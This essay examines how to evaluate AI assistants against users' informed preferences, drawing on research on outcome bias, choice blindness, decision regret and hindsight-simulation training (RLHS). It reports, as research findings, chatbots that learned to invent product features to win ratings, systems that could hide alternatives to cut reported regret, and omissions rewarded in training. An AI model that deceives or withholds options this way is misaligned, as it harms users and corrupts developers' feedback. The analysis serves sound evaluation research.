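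Baron and Hershey also report that participants who were asked said they should not take outcomes into account, but took them into account anyway. In their experiments with monetary gambles, people also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly. Similarly, the travellers sent to the nearer airport would think more highly of that choice if they heard that they would have missed the train.

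If nobody knows what odds a decision-maker faced, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision. Over many similar decisions, outcomes can also be used to estimate the odds. If 400 of the 1,000 travellers miss a train that the system gave them an 80% chance of catching, its forecast was wrong, and an informed traveller would have used the true figure of about 60%. This is a reason to check a system's forecasts of events against what happened and to score its predictions of preferences separately.

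### Growing to like the choice

People may also come to prefer an option because they chose it. Jack Brehm tested this in 1956 with the free-choice paradigm, in which participants rate several items, choose between two that they rated similarly, and then rate everything again. The "spread" is how much the gap between the ratings of the chosen and rejected items grows, and it was positive in dozens of studies. One explanation is that people play down the drawbacks of what they picked because those drawbacks make them uncomfortable. Another is that they learn what they like by observing their own choices.

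Chen and Risen objected in 2010 that the spread could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Suppose a woman's true ratings are 6 for Lisbon and 4 for Porto, but she is distracted and gives both a 5. She will usually choose Lisbon because she likes it more, even though her first ratings didn't show the difference. When she rates the cities again, her answers will tend to be closer to 6 and 4, so the gap will have grown by about two points even though she likes each city as much as before.

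Chen and Risen also offered a proof that the design always produces a positive spread in this way. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the proof is wrong by building a model that meets all its assumptions, in which preferences never change but the spread can be negative. The claim does hold when the two first ratings are equal, as in the Lisbon example. Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the design is flawed, but that a bias with no fixed direction cannot easily explain decades of positive results. They add that the size of the effect is in doubt and that studies that did not find it may have gone unpublished.

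Better designs avoid the problem by using a choice that reveals nothing. In a 2010 study, Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between two holiday destinations that would supposedly flash on a screen too quickly to see. The screen actually showed only meaningless strings. The experimenters then showed two real destinations and said which one the person had picked. Believing they had chosen a destination was enough to make people rate it more highly later, although their rating of the other one did not fall.

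The traveller may therefore later give a warmer endorsement to an assistant that asks her to press "confirm" than to one that books on its own, even if both predict her informed preference equally well.

People can defend a choice they did not make. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, review experiments on this effect, called choice blindness. In the best-known experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained why. On some trials, the experimenter first used a card trick to hand them the photo they had rejected. Most of the time they did not notice, and some justified the choice with details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Shoppers who chose between two jams by taste or two teas by smell noticed a swap in no more than a third of trials.

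A swap can also change what people choose next. In a later version, participants saw the same pairs of faces twice. They repeated their original choice 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56% of the time after a swap.

The effect also occurs with political opinions. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, researchers asked people in the street to fill in a survey on twelve campaign issues. The researchers then secretly altered the answers to favour the opposing political bloc and asked people to explain them. Participants noticed only about a fifth of the altered answers, and those who did notice nearly always assumed they had misread the question. When participants stated their voting intention again, 10% had switched sides and another 22% had gone from supporting one side to being undecided.

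These experiments relied on deliberate deception, and the researchers measured most of the changes within one session. But an assistant can also misreport a preference by accident. If a traveller who asked for comfort reads "I put price first, as you asked", she may accept this as her own view and endorse the booking on that basis. Evaluators should show people a record of their original request before asking for a verdict, as BITE does.

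### Being glad either way

Even a well-informed, unbiased person may be glad about a choice that wasn't right. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where reasoning from future gladness seems sound. If she works on her paper tonight instead of going to the cinema, she will be glad tomorrow, so she should work on it. Harman then applies the same reasoning to a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a child. If the girl has the child, she will love him and be glad she had him, but few people would conclude that she should have him.

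The reasoning appears to rest on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later prefer it, that this preference will be reasonable, and that she will then be no worse informed and no worse at judging value. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs aim at the truth, which does not change. Harman argues that preferences are different, because what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom one loves. The mother can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably prefer the life in which she has her son. Her love for him gives her a reason for this preference that she did not have at fourteen.

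One could reply that the mother's love has distorted her judgement and that she ought to wish she had waited. Harman answers that nothing is wrong with her judgement, since she sees that waiting would have been better in most respects and still prefers the life that contains her son. A more contested example is whether parents should give a deaf baby an implant that would let him hear. Harman thinks they should, even though if they refused it, they would later be glad they had, because they would love the person he had become. Many deaf advocates reject that verdict. The case against the principle requires only the weaker claim that the parents' future gladness does not oblige them to refuse the implant.

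Harman asks what a person should choose, whereas an evaluator wants to know what that person would have chosen if informed. A fourteen-year-old who knew all the facts might still decide to have the child, and a system that predicted this would be accurate even if the decision was unwise. The argument matters for measurement because it shows that being glad of an outcome later doesn't establish that one would have preferred it earlier. Suppose an assistant steers a woman towards a job in Leeds over one in Bristol, and she is glad she went because she meets her husband there. Had she known the pay and hours of both jobs, she would have chosen Bristol, and she would probably have been glad of that too.

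If people say they are glad 95% of the time when the system predicted correctly and 95% of the time when it did not, their answers carry no information about its accuracy, however many the evaluator collects. If the second figure were 30%, each "glad" would roughly triple the odds that the prediction was right (0.95 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 3.2). Harman's evening at the cinema resembles this second case, because she would not have been glad to have put off the paper. Later endorsement is therefore most informative about choices that people can judge dispassionately afterwards, such as a hotel or a phone contract, and least informative about choices that bring new attachments.

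In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) considers one person deciding for another and justifying it by saying "you'll be glad I did it". This is the case closest to an assistant's. Howard argues that the justification has limits, particularly where the decision may change who the other person becomes. An assistant that relied on it could excuse almost any choice its user would grow used to.

### Experiences that change the judge

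In *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul raises a problem that people face before they make a choice. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned without them, such as how a new fruit tastes. Others change her core preferences or her sense of who she is. Having a child may do both.

According to Friedman, Paul argues that a rational choice requires preferences based on information about the outcomes. People normally get this information by imagining what each outcome would be like for them. They cannot do this for a transformative experience, because they lack the knowledge that only the experience provides. They could rely on statistics or other people's reports, but Paul thinks this would alienate them from their own choice. Paul therefore concludes that nobody can choose such an experience both rationally and authentically.

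If Paul is right, evaluators cannot ask the person before the choice for the preference that the system is supposed to predict, because she cannot yet form it. They can ask her afterwards, but by then the experience may have changed the values by which she judges it. Harman gives the example of joining the army reserves in peacetime. A recruit who now likes his own laziness and his habit of challenging authority expects to become tough and respectful and to be pleased about it, but his later approval would come from values that he doesn't yet hold.

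Friedman disputes several steps of Paul's argument. Someone deciding whether to have a child can spend time with children, talk to parents and work out the cost. She might still turn out to be unlike other parents, but everyone acts on evidence that might not apply to them. How parenthood feels is only one of many considerations, including whether she can afford it and whether she wants to give someone a life. Friedman also sees no clear reason why a long-held wish for children should be inauthentic just because the person did not reach it by imagining the result. Paul suggests that people could choose based on whether they want new experiences, but Friedman finds it absurd that a taste for novelty could make the decision rational and authentic when years of careful thought could not.

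These replies work well against the problem of missing knowledge. The problem is even smaller for an evaluator, because the list of facts doesn't have to include exactly how the outcome will feel. A woman who has never tasted durian can decide whether to order it after hearing that it is creamy and smells of onions. If she orders it and hates it, a prediction that she would order it was still correct. Her reaction to the first bite is better evidence of what she will order next time.

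Friedman discusses experiences that teach a person something, but not those that change a person's values. When values change, more information does not settle whether the earlier or later judgment counts. A recruit and the soldier he becomes may agree on every fact and still disagree about whether he should have enlisted. An evaluator has to decide in advance whose judgment the system is meant to predict. If it is the recruit's, the system should not be scored against the soldier's approval, however sincere and well informed the soldier is.

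## Regret as a sign that a prediction was wrong

Regret is a person's later wish to have chosen differently. Unlike a rating, it can appear without anyone asking for it, as when someone returns a purchase. It also compares what the person got with an alternative, which satisfaction does not. If a traveller wishes she had flown to the nearer airport, a system that predicted she would not want to fly there was probably wrong. But people who never discover what they missed won't regret their choice, and people can regret choices that were right.

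### A number and a feeling

In decision theory, regret is the best payoff a person could have had minus the payoff she got. If flying from the nearer airport would have left the traveller €30 better off overall, her regret in this sense is €30, even if she never hears of that flight. Some methods of learning preferences assume that people's judgements follow this quantity.

Felt regret is an emotion that depends on what the person knows. In *Would I regret being different?*, Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025) define regret as the bad feeling that comes from learning that a rejected option would have turned out better. They take this definition from the regret theory that Bell, Loomes and Sugden developed in 1982.

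Luck also affects the number and the feeling differently. Take the earlier gamble, with a 20% risk of a €180 taxi on the cheap flight and €50 extra for the nearer airport. If she takes the cheap flight and misses the train, her regret is €130 (180 − 50), even though the cheap flight was the right choice. Averaged over many travellers, however, the number still ranks the flights correctly. The cheap flight produces an average regret of €26 (0.2 × 130), and the nearer airport produces €40 (0.8 × 50), because four in five of its passengers paid extra for nothing. The €14 difference is the amount the cheap flight saves on average. Felt regret may not rank the flights correctly, because passengers who chose the nearer airport seldom find out that they would have caught the train.

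### The Decision Regret Scale

Much of the research on felt regret comes from medicine, where the usual questionnaire is the Decision Regret Scale, which Brehaut and colleagues published in 2003. People say how far they agree with five statements about a decision. *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict* describes the scoring. Each answer earns 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, with more points for more regret, and the final score is the average. The traveller might answer like this:

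| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree | 25 |
| I regret the choice | Neither | 50 |
| I would choose the same again | Disagree | 75 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree | 25 |
| The decision was wise | Neither | 50 |

Her score is 45. The scale has no standard cut-off, so whether that is a lot depends on the researcher. According to *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret*, researchers commonly treat any score above 0 as some regret and a score above 25 as important regret.

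The cut-off matters because someone who ticks "agree" for the three favourable statements and "disagree" for the other two, never "strongly", scores exactly 25 without expressing any regret. This may explain an odd result in *Decision regret after partial nephrectomy for benign small renal masses* (Nalagatla, Asif and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 58 people whose surgeons had removed a kidney growth that might have been cancer but proved harmless. Sixteen scored 25 or more, which the researchers counted as clinically significant regret, but only three agreed that they regretted their choice.

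The same people can also report different levels of regret depending on the question. In *Psychological distress does not predict decisional regret in patients undergoing spinal reconstruction*, 41% of 112 patients reported no regret on the scale, while 63% gave the regret-free answer, "Definitely yes", to a single question.

Average regret scores in medicine are low. *Decision regret after robot-assisted radical prostatectomy* (Longoni, Zaurito and colleagues, 2025) combined ten studies of men who had robot-assisted prostate removal and found an average score of about 15. Averages across a wider range of health decisions are similar. *Systematic review and meta-analysis on the prevalence and determinants of decision regret* (Men, Chen and colleagues) estimated that 24.8% of older people with chronic diseases regretted a treatment decision, but results varied so much between studies that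 this average may be close to the rate in only a few of them.

Regret in these studies seems to depend heavily on how the treatment turned out, which is a problem for an evaluator. Men and colleagues found that incontinence after treatment doubled the odds of regret, while insufficient information raised them by only 9%. The two figures may not be on comparable scales, and the second comes from just three studies. In *Function drives 1‐year decision regret in radical prostatectomy*, Hirtsiefer, Kümmel and colleagues (2026) surveyed 419 men a year after prostate surgery. Those with worse urinary and sexual symptoms regretted the operation more. Those whose cancer showed signs of returning did not regret it more, but there were only 26 of them.

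Of these men, 54% said their erectile function was worse than they had expected, yet the average regret score was only 9. That low average doesn't show how many would have chosen surgery with accurate expectations. Perhaps most would have, in which case a system that recommended it would have been right, or perhaps some would have refused and have since made peace with the result.

Asking about a particular alternative reveals more than asking about regret. Of Nalagatla and colleagues' 58 patients, 17 said they would have preferred a biopsy first, nearly six times as many as agreed that they regretted their choice. But this question is also flawed, because the patients already knew that the growth was harmless, which nobody could have told them before the operation. It would have been better to ask whether they would have wanted a biopsy knowing only that 20–30% of the small growths surgeons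 remove turn out to be benign.

The scale also works outside medicine, in the limited sense that its five answers tend to agree with one another. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, tested it on Italian students who imagined everyday choices, such as watching a film or cleaning the house. Students who described themselves as careful, rational decision-makers reported more regret, and those who described themselves as spontaneous reported less. An assistant that attracts careful users could therefore have a higher regret score than a rival whose predictions are no better.

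### Returns, chat logs and social media

Returning something takes effort, so a return is often stronger evidence of regret than a complaint on a questionnaire. That effort also stops many people from returning things they regret buying. A shopper who slightly prefers a refund to a jacket will keep the jacket if sending it back takes an hour. Free collection would raise the shop's return rate even if its recommendations stayed the same. Some returns involve no regret, as when a shopper orders two sizes intending to keep one. Cancellations have similar problems, since people forget to cancel subscriptions they no longer want and cancel good ones when money is short.

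Chat logs sometimes contain explicit regret, such as "I should never have sent that". But like the Claude conversations, they leave out the regret of anyone who never comes back to express it.

Researchers can also ask people about regret soon after they do something. Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Scroll Again*, did this with 21 people, mostly students, for a week. Each time participants closed a social media app, they got a notification to rate their regret from 1 to 7 and report whether they had spent more or less time than intended. The phone logged app use, and an $80 smartwatch recorded heart rate, movement and skin temperature.

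Over 1,445 sessions, the average rating was 3.46. In a model that included both factors, regret was much more strongly associated with overshooting the intended time (coefficient 0.72) than with session length (0.18). People reported the overshoot and the regret together, so a person annoyed with herself could exaggerate both, which may explain part of the difference. But Ahmed and colleagues review earlier research with a similar result. Across 86,402 sessions of app use, opening the app out of habit predicted which sessions people found problematic, but session length did not.

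Ahmed and colleagues then tried to predict regret before a session began. They counted a session as regretted if its rating was above that person's own median, so the label means more regret than usual for that person, even if they regret little overall. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen regretted session a higher score than a randomly chosen other one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For people whose earlier ratings the model had, the AUC was 0.732 with phone data alone and only slightly higher, 0.740, with watch data added. For new people, the figures were 0.536 and 0.555, barely better than guessing.

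Even 0.74 may overstate how well the model predicts regret. The researchers divided each person's sessions between training and testing at random, and they gave the model the day of the week. In a study lasting about a week, this nearly identifies the date. The model could have learned from some of Tuesday's sessions that Tuesday was a bad day, then applied that to the rest. Testing it on later days would show whether it can anticipate regret.

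Social media is a good case for measuring regret, because people usually know what else they could have been doing. However, some of the people Ahmed and colleagues interviewed had known all along that they were avoiding work. They already knew the relevant facts, so their regret does not show that they would have chosen differently if informed. Another picked up her phone to relax before bed and found that two hours had passed. Her regret is better evidence, since she might have left the phone alone if she had known how long she would spend on it.

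### From a wrong prediction to a reported regret

Suppose a system books a cheap flight for a traveller who, if informed, would have paid more to use a nearer airport. An evaluator will hear of her regret only if she discovers that a better flight existed, connects her bad night to the booking, and admits that she wishes the system had chosen differently.

Suppose half of such travellers discover the other flight, 60% of those connect it to their booking, and 70% of those admit their regret. Only 21% of wrong predictions then produce a report (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7). If the system makes 1,000 bookings and gets 200 wrong, 42 of the 200 travellers report regret and 158 do not. Now suppose 5% of the other 800 also report regret, for reasons unrelated to the prediction. That adds 40 false alarms, almost half of the 82 reports. The regret rate is then 8.2%, although the true error rate is 20%.

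The system can lower its regret rate by hiding other flights from travellers. If it stops mentioning them, and only 10% of the wrongly booked travellers discover the better one, their reports of regret fall from 42 to about 8. The regret rate drops to about 4.8%, though the bookings are no better. A developer who trained a system to minimise reported regret would reward this concealment.

People who keep a false belief fail to discover a better option. Claude users who had acted on false beliefs the model endorsed, for example, still gave it high ratings. People may also never see the alternative. Hirtsiefer and colleagues found that men about to have prostate surgery were poorly informed about how robotic surgery compares with open surgery, which controls cancer equally well. A man who has one operation does not find out how the other would have gone.

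Even a traveller who knows about the other flight may blame the railway for her night in the terminal. Or she may blame the booking but not say so, especially if the person asking helped make it. Nalagatla and colleagues' patients, for instance, answered questions from the hospital that had operated on them.

Regret after a correct prediction often comes from bad luck. Because of outcome bias, a traveller who accepted a 20% risk of missing a train and then missed it may regret a choice that was right. Mood may also cause such regret, but the evidence is mixed. Anxious patients reported more regret in some studies, whereas Men and colleagues found no significant link between regret and anxiety or depression.

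### Regret over choosing AI

Kornowicz and colleagues directly tested how social norms affect regret. They asked people in the UK to imagine being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis. The new employee sees that others usually consult a senior analyst, or that they usually use an AI tool such as ChatGPT. The employee picks one of the two, and the client complains that the report lacks critical insights. The researchers randomly varied the norm, the employee's choice, and whether the norm came from a manager or from colleagues, which made eight versions. Each participant read one version and then filled in the Decision Regret Scale as if they were the employee.

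The analysis covered 245 people. Combining the versions with a manager and with colleagues gives these average ratings, where 5 is the most regret:

| Employee's choice | Others ask the analyst | Others use AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 4.32 | 3.90 |
| Senior analyst | 3.19 | 3.25 |

Choosing AI instead of the analyst raised regret by 0.89 points on average, and going against the norm raised it by 0.25. On average, people who chose AI regretted it less when everyone else was using it too, but the norm made little difference to the regret of people who chose the analyst. Whether the norm came from a manager or from colleagues made no significant difference.

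The client's complaint was identical in every version, and nothing in the story showed that the other source would have done better. Several participants gave as their reason that an experienced analyst would have written a stronger report. That assumption may be reasonable, but it is a belief about AI in general, so regret based on it is weak evidence about whether this particular choice was wrong. The participants were also reacting to a choice that somebody else had made for them in a story, so the size of the effect in real decisions is uncertain. In earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, breaking the norm mattered more than using AI.

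Comparing an AI adviser with a human one by counting regrets would therefore probably be unfair to the AI. Comparing two AI systems avoids most of this problem, but comparing one system's regret rates several years apart does not, because regret may fall simply as more people use AI.

### Regretting actions and inactions

An assistant can be wrong by doing something or by leaving something undone, and people may not regret the two equally. In a 1994 study, Gilovich and Medvec asked 32 people at bus stops and laundromats in Ithaca, New York, to think of their biggest regrets. Looking back on the past week, 17 people most regretted something they had done and 15 something they had not done. Looking back on their whole lives, 27 most regretted something they had not done.

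*A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets* (Richardson and Gilovich, 2023) repeated the study with 2,600 visitors to a Chicago museum. Of those asked about the past few days, 58% were more troubled by an action than by a failure to act, compared with 51% of those asked about their whole lives. The shift was in the same direction as before but much smaller, and regrets about inaction were not the majority even over a lifetime. Richardson and Gilovich suggest this is because many of the visitors were children, who have had less time to regret missed chances.

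Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated four of the 1994 studies with 988 people online. Three showed the original pattern, though more weakly. The fourth, which the museum also repeated, did not. Towers, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *What Makes for the Most Intense Regrets?*, found that people's life regrets were more often about inaction, but regrets about actions were slightly more intense. They found no sign that regrets about inaction grow stronger with time.

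Gilovich and Medvec's explanation is that people do more to repair the damage from their actions than from their inaction, and that over the years they forget the worries that held them back and imagine that the missed opportunity would have gone well. The two kinds of regret may also feel different. *Varieties of regret* (1998), which Gilovich and Medvec wrote with Daniel Kahneman, links regrets about actions mainly to "hot" emotions such as anger. Kahneman had argued that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very troubling.

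These findings suggest that early follow-up will make systems that act look worse than systems that don't, even when both make the same number of mistakes. Suppose one assistant moves 100 travellers to the nearer airport when they would have preferred the cheap flight, and another leaves 100 on the cheap flight when they would have preferred the nearer airport. An evaluator who asks within a few days will probably hear more regrets and angrier complaints about the first assistant. Yeung also found that people attach more responsibility to actions than to inactions, over both short and long periods.

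However, all these studies concern what people did or failed to do themselves. When an assistant decides whether to change a booking, the traveller has only trusted it, and she may regret that trust whether it acts or does nothing. Expectations could also reverse the pattern. After a night in a terminal, she may expect the assistant to intervene and be angrier if it does nothing.

### Predicting one's own regret

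An evaluator who cannot wait might ask the traveller beforehand how much she would regret each outcome, but people are not very good at predicting regret. *Looking forward to looking backward* (Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues, 2004) reports four studies comparing the regret people expected with the regret they felt. Subway riders overestimated how much more regret and self-blame they would feel after narrowly missing a train than after missing it by a wide margin. Students made the same mistake about nearly winning a contest. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise.

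People can overpredict or underpredict their regret. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* found that people who had made reasonably high offers in a negotiation and unexpectedly failed felt less regret than they had predicted. Students who received higher marks than expected slightly underpredicted their regret, though the evidence for this was marginal.

If the traveller overestimates how bad she would feel about missing the last train, she may pay €50 to avoid a feeling that would have passed by the next morning. A system that predicts she will pay is still correct if the stated facts include only the flights and trains. If they also include how people usually feel after missing a train, she might take the cheap flight instead.

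People are good at avoiding self-blame, which also makes a lack of regret harder to interpret. A traveller who has talked herself out of regretting a booking looks the same in the data as one who was right to make it.

### Regret among buyers

Researchers often compare systems by their regret rates. In one shopping experiment, the rates for two versions of an assistant were 64% and 23%. If researchers count only people who bought something, they can rank the systems in the wrong order.

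Suppose two systems each advise 100 similar people about a product. System A recommends it freely, and system B discourages most people from buying it. The last column shows how many people did not buy it but would have been glad to if they had known the facts.

| System | Buyers | Buyers who regret it | Regret rate | Non-buyers who missed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 18 | 20% | 0 |
| B | 20 | 2 | 10% | 40 |

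B's regret rate is half A's, but B made 42 mistakes and A made 18. The 40 people who missed out have nothing to return or complain about, and most will never learn that the product would have suited them.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Let a regretted purchase be w times as bad as a missed one. A's mistakes add up to 18w and B's to 2w + 40, so A is better whenever w is below 2.5. For a cheap product that people can return, w is probably low. For a timeshare, w could be much higher than 2.5, which would make B better.

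To find the missing mistakes, the evaluator has to contact people who did not buy. She could pick 20 of B's 80 non-buyers at random, tell them the relevant facts and offer them the product on the original terms. If ten accept, she would estimate that 40 of the 80 would have wanted the product if informed, with a 95% margin of error of about 15. Even at the bottom of that range, B made about 27 mistakes, more than A's 18.

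## Training on simulated hindsight

Finding out how people feel about advice after they have lived with the results can take weeks, and training an assistant requires thousands of judgements. Developers also shouldn't let people suffer the effects of bad advice just to collect their ratings. Simulated hindsight avoids both problems by having a model generate the likely consequences of following the advice and showing them to an evaluator before the evaluator gives feedback.

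*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), a training method based on this idea. The paper compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which evaluators respond as soon as the conversation ends. The final version appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference in July 2026.

### From conversation to feedback

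RLHS adds two steps between the conversation and the feedback. For the traveller, the process would go like this:

1. **Conversation:** Two assistants each help her look for a cheap flight. One tells her about the distance and the last train, and the other leaves them out.
2. **Decision:** After each conversation, a real or simulated traveller picks a flight.
3. **Outcome:** A world model, which predicts what would happen after a given action, simulates the result of each choice. One result might be a midnight landing 90 km from the city with no train.
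4. **Feedback:** An evaluator, either a person or a language model, sees both conversations and both outcomes and says which assistant was better.

The developer then trains the assistant on these comparisons, as in RLHF.

The simulated outcome can give the evaluator different amounts of information. With "partial hindsight", the evaluator learns roughly what a customer would find out in ordinary life, such as whether the television she bought has the resolution she needed. "Oracle hindsight" adds information about the televisions she didn't buy.

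### Removing the reward for false hopes

Liang and colleagues define a person's utility as the sum of what she gets at each step after the conversation, with later steps counting for less:

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), summed from t = k to t = k + N

The conversation ends at time k. At each later time t, sₜ is the state of the world, aₜ is her action and r is how good the result is for her, given her preferences θ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

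Now let z be her state of mind when the conversation ends, including what she believes. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the utility she would get on average if the world were really in state s and she acted on z. There are two ways to average this over the possible states of the world:

Foresight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

Hindsight value = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

The foresight value uses the traveller's own belief about the world, b, so it measures how well she expects things to go. The hindsight value uses the world model's belief, P, which is based on the model's own information, w.

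The assistant's answer changes z. In the foresight value, z affects both what she will do and how well she expects it to turn out, so an assistant can score highly by making a bad choice look good. In the hindsight value, z matters only through what she does. If the world model's prompt included the assistant's answer, a false claim that the flight lands in the city could lead it to simulate a short taxi ride, so in practice the developer leaves the conversation out of the prompt.

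In the earlier example, the cheap flight saves €50 and a night in the terminal is as bad as losing €80. If the assistant omits the facts, the traveller books the cheap flight and thinks it is €42 better than using the nearer airport. If the assistant tells her the facts, she chooses the nearer airport, which scores 0. Immediate feedback therefore favours the omission. Once she is stranded in the terminal in the simulation, the omission scores −30 and the honest answer still scores 0.

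Liang and colleagues argue that the method works even with an inaccurate world model, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user. The assistant gains nothing by trying to change those errors, but it can still benefit from them. Suppose the world model wrongly gives the traveller a 50% chance of finding a night bus. The cheap flight then looks €10 better on average (50 − 0.5 × 80), and training rewards the assistant for not mentioning the trains, because a traveller who knew about them would choose the other flight. Hindsight simulation therefore removes the reward for misleading people only where the world model is right about which choice is better for them.

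The separation is also less complete in practice than in the formula, because the evaluator has read the conversation as well as the outcome and may still rate an assistant higher for being charming.

### How far ahead to simulate

A simulation has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues show that stopping after N steps changes the estimated difference in utility between two assistants by at most

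γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Each omitted step can add at most the reward range to the difference, before discounting, and the discounts on those steps add up to γ^(N+1)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, the largest possible difference over an endless future is 10. The error from stopping at step N is at most about 1.09 for N = 20 and 0.046 for N = 50.

The paper then applies the bound to an evaluator who follows the σ rule, so the further ahead the better outcome is, the more likely she is to choose it. If one outcome is truly better by 1, she should prefer it 73% of the time. At N = 20, the bound guarantees only that she will prefer it between 48% and 89% of the time. At N = 50, the range narrows to between 72% and 74%.

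The bound covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the simulated steps are accurate. It also depends heavily on the discount. With γ = 0.99, the error at N = 50 could be as large as 60 out of a possible 100. That might not matter to someone choosing a television, but someone choosing a career cares about what happens decades later, which would also be hardest for a world model to predict.

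Luck creates another problem, even for an evaluator with no outcome bias. Suppose the cheap flight gives the traveller a 20% chance of missing the last train and needing a €300 taxi. That risk costs her €60 on average, so she does better to pay €50 more for the nearer airport. But if the evaluator sees only one simulated future per comparison, the cheap flight turns out better about four times out of five. If €20 counts as one unit of reward, the evaluator prefers the cheap flight about 74% of the time under the σ rule, and training would teach the system to recommend it. A comparison records which option won but not by how much, so rare, large losses count for too little. Showing the evaluator many simulated futures at once would help.

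### Experiments with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS in three settings: shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. In each conversation, a chatbot helps a customer choose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot can see a table that lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified, but the customer has to ask. She has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and in some versions she also wants the lowest price.

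The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer and the evaluator, and served as the world model in the main experiments. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and they tested the trained chatbots on 1,200 further examples.

The researchers set the customer's requirement themselves, so they could score the advice objectively. Their measure, "true utility," is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that doesn't meet the requirement. If her purchase meets it, the score is the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price she paid. For example, if she needs 8K resolution and the two televisions that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

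The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The researchers rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, larger world model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Partial hindsight, chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback earned the chatbot nearly perfect ratings, but its average utility was −0.71, which means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight training produced more honest answers and a positive utility but much lower ratings, so a developer who looked only at ratings would have kept the worse chatbot.

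Training with DPO, which adjusts a model directly from comparisons without a separate reward model, gave similar results. Utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with partial hindsight. Immediate feedback lowered utility significantly more with PPO than with DPO. In the restaurant and course settings, which used Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction but lowered utility, while hindsight training raised utility.

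The chatbot's own model did almost as well as the larger world model, but the task was fairly easy for a world model. The outcome depended mostly on whether a product had a particular feature, which is easier to work out than what happens to someone who lands at an unfamiliar airport at midnight.

Some of the honesty carried over to other tasks. On a standard set of tests for made-up answers, Llama-3-8B averaged 0.44 before either kind of training, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback about shopping, and 0.50 after hindsight training. Sycophancy changed only slightly.

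Liang and colleagues checked their language model against people because it played both the customer and the judge. In ten scenarios, 30 participants each dealt with two shops' chatbots and said which shop they preferred. The model agreed with the majority in all ten, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. Ten scenarios is a small test, since a judge that agreed with the majority only 80% of the time would still get all ten right about one time in nine. Comparing the model only with the majority also treats a 16–14 split the same as a unanimous vote. Participants apparently saw no outcomes before choosing, so the check is weak evidence of whether the model judges outcomes as people do.

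### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people in the United States. Each participant received a requirement and a list of products with hidden features, asked a chatbot about them and decided whether to buy. The chatbot was a version of Llama-3-8B trained on either immediate feedback or partial hindsight. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

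| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Later rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The hindsight-trained chatbot's rating then stayed the same, while the other's fell by more than a point. Higher immediate ratings went with higher true utility among people who used the hindsight-trained chatbot, but there was no significant relationship in the other group. Immediate approval may therefore be a better measure of utility when the assistant is honest, because users then know more about what they are rating.

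The differences are large, but the reported p-values, such as 4 in 100 million for the later rating, are probably too small. The study used only ten scenarios, and the researchers generated the chatbots' replies in advance. The ten people who used the same chatbot in the same scenario probably read much the same text, so their ratings were not independent. Liang and colleagues report that the hindsight-trained chatbot did consistently better across the scenarios, and this consistency is more reassuring than the p-values.

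Non-buyers learned nothing new before giving their second rating, so someone who bought nothing because a chatbot wrongly told her that no product was suitable had no reason to lower her score. The regret rates also exclude her.

Training on partial hindsight can reward the same kind of silent omission that misled the traveller. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. It met her requirement, so she had no reason to complain, and she never learned that she could have saved $180. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse, since it recommended a $584 model whose listing didn't say whether the racks were adjustable. To prevent such omissions, the simulated outcome has to cover the rejected options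 too.

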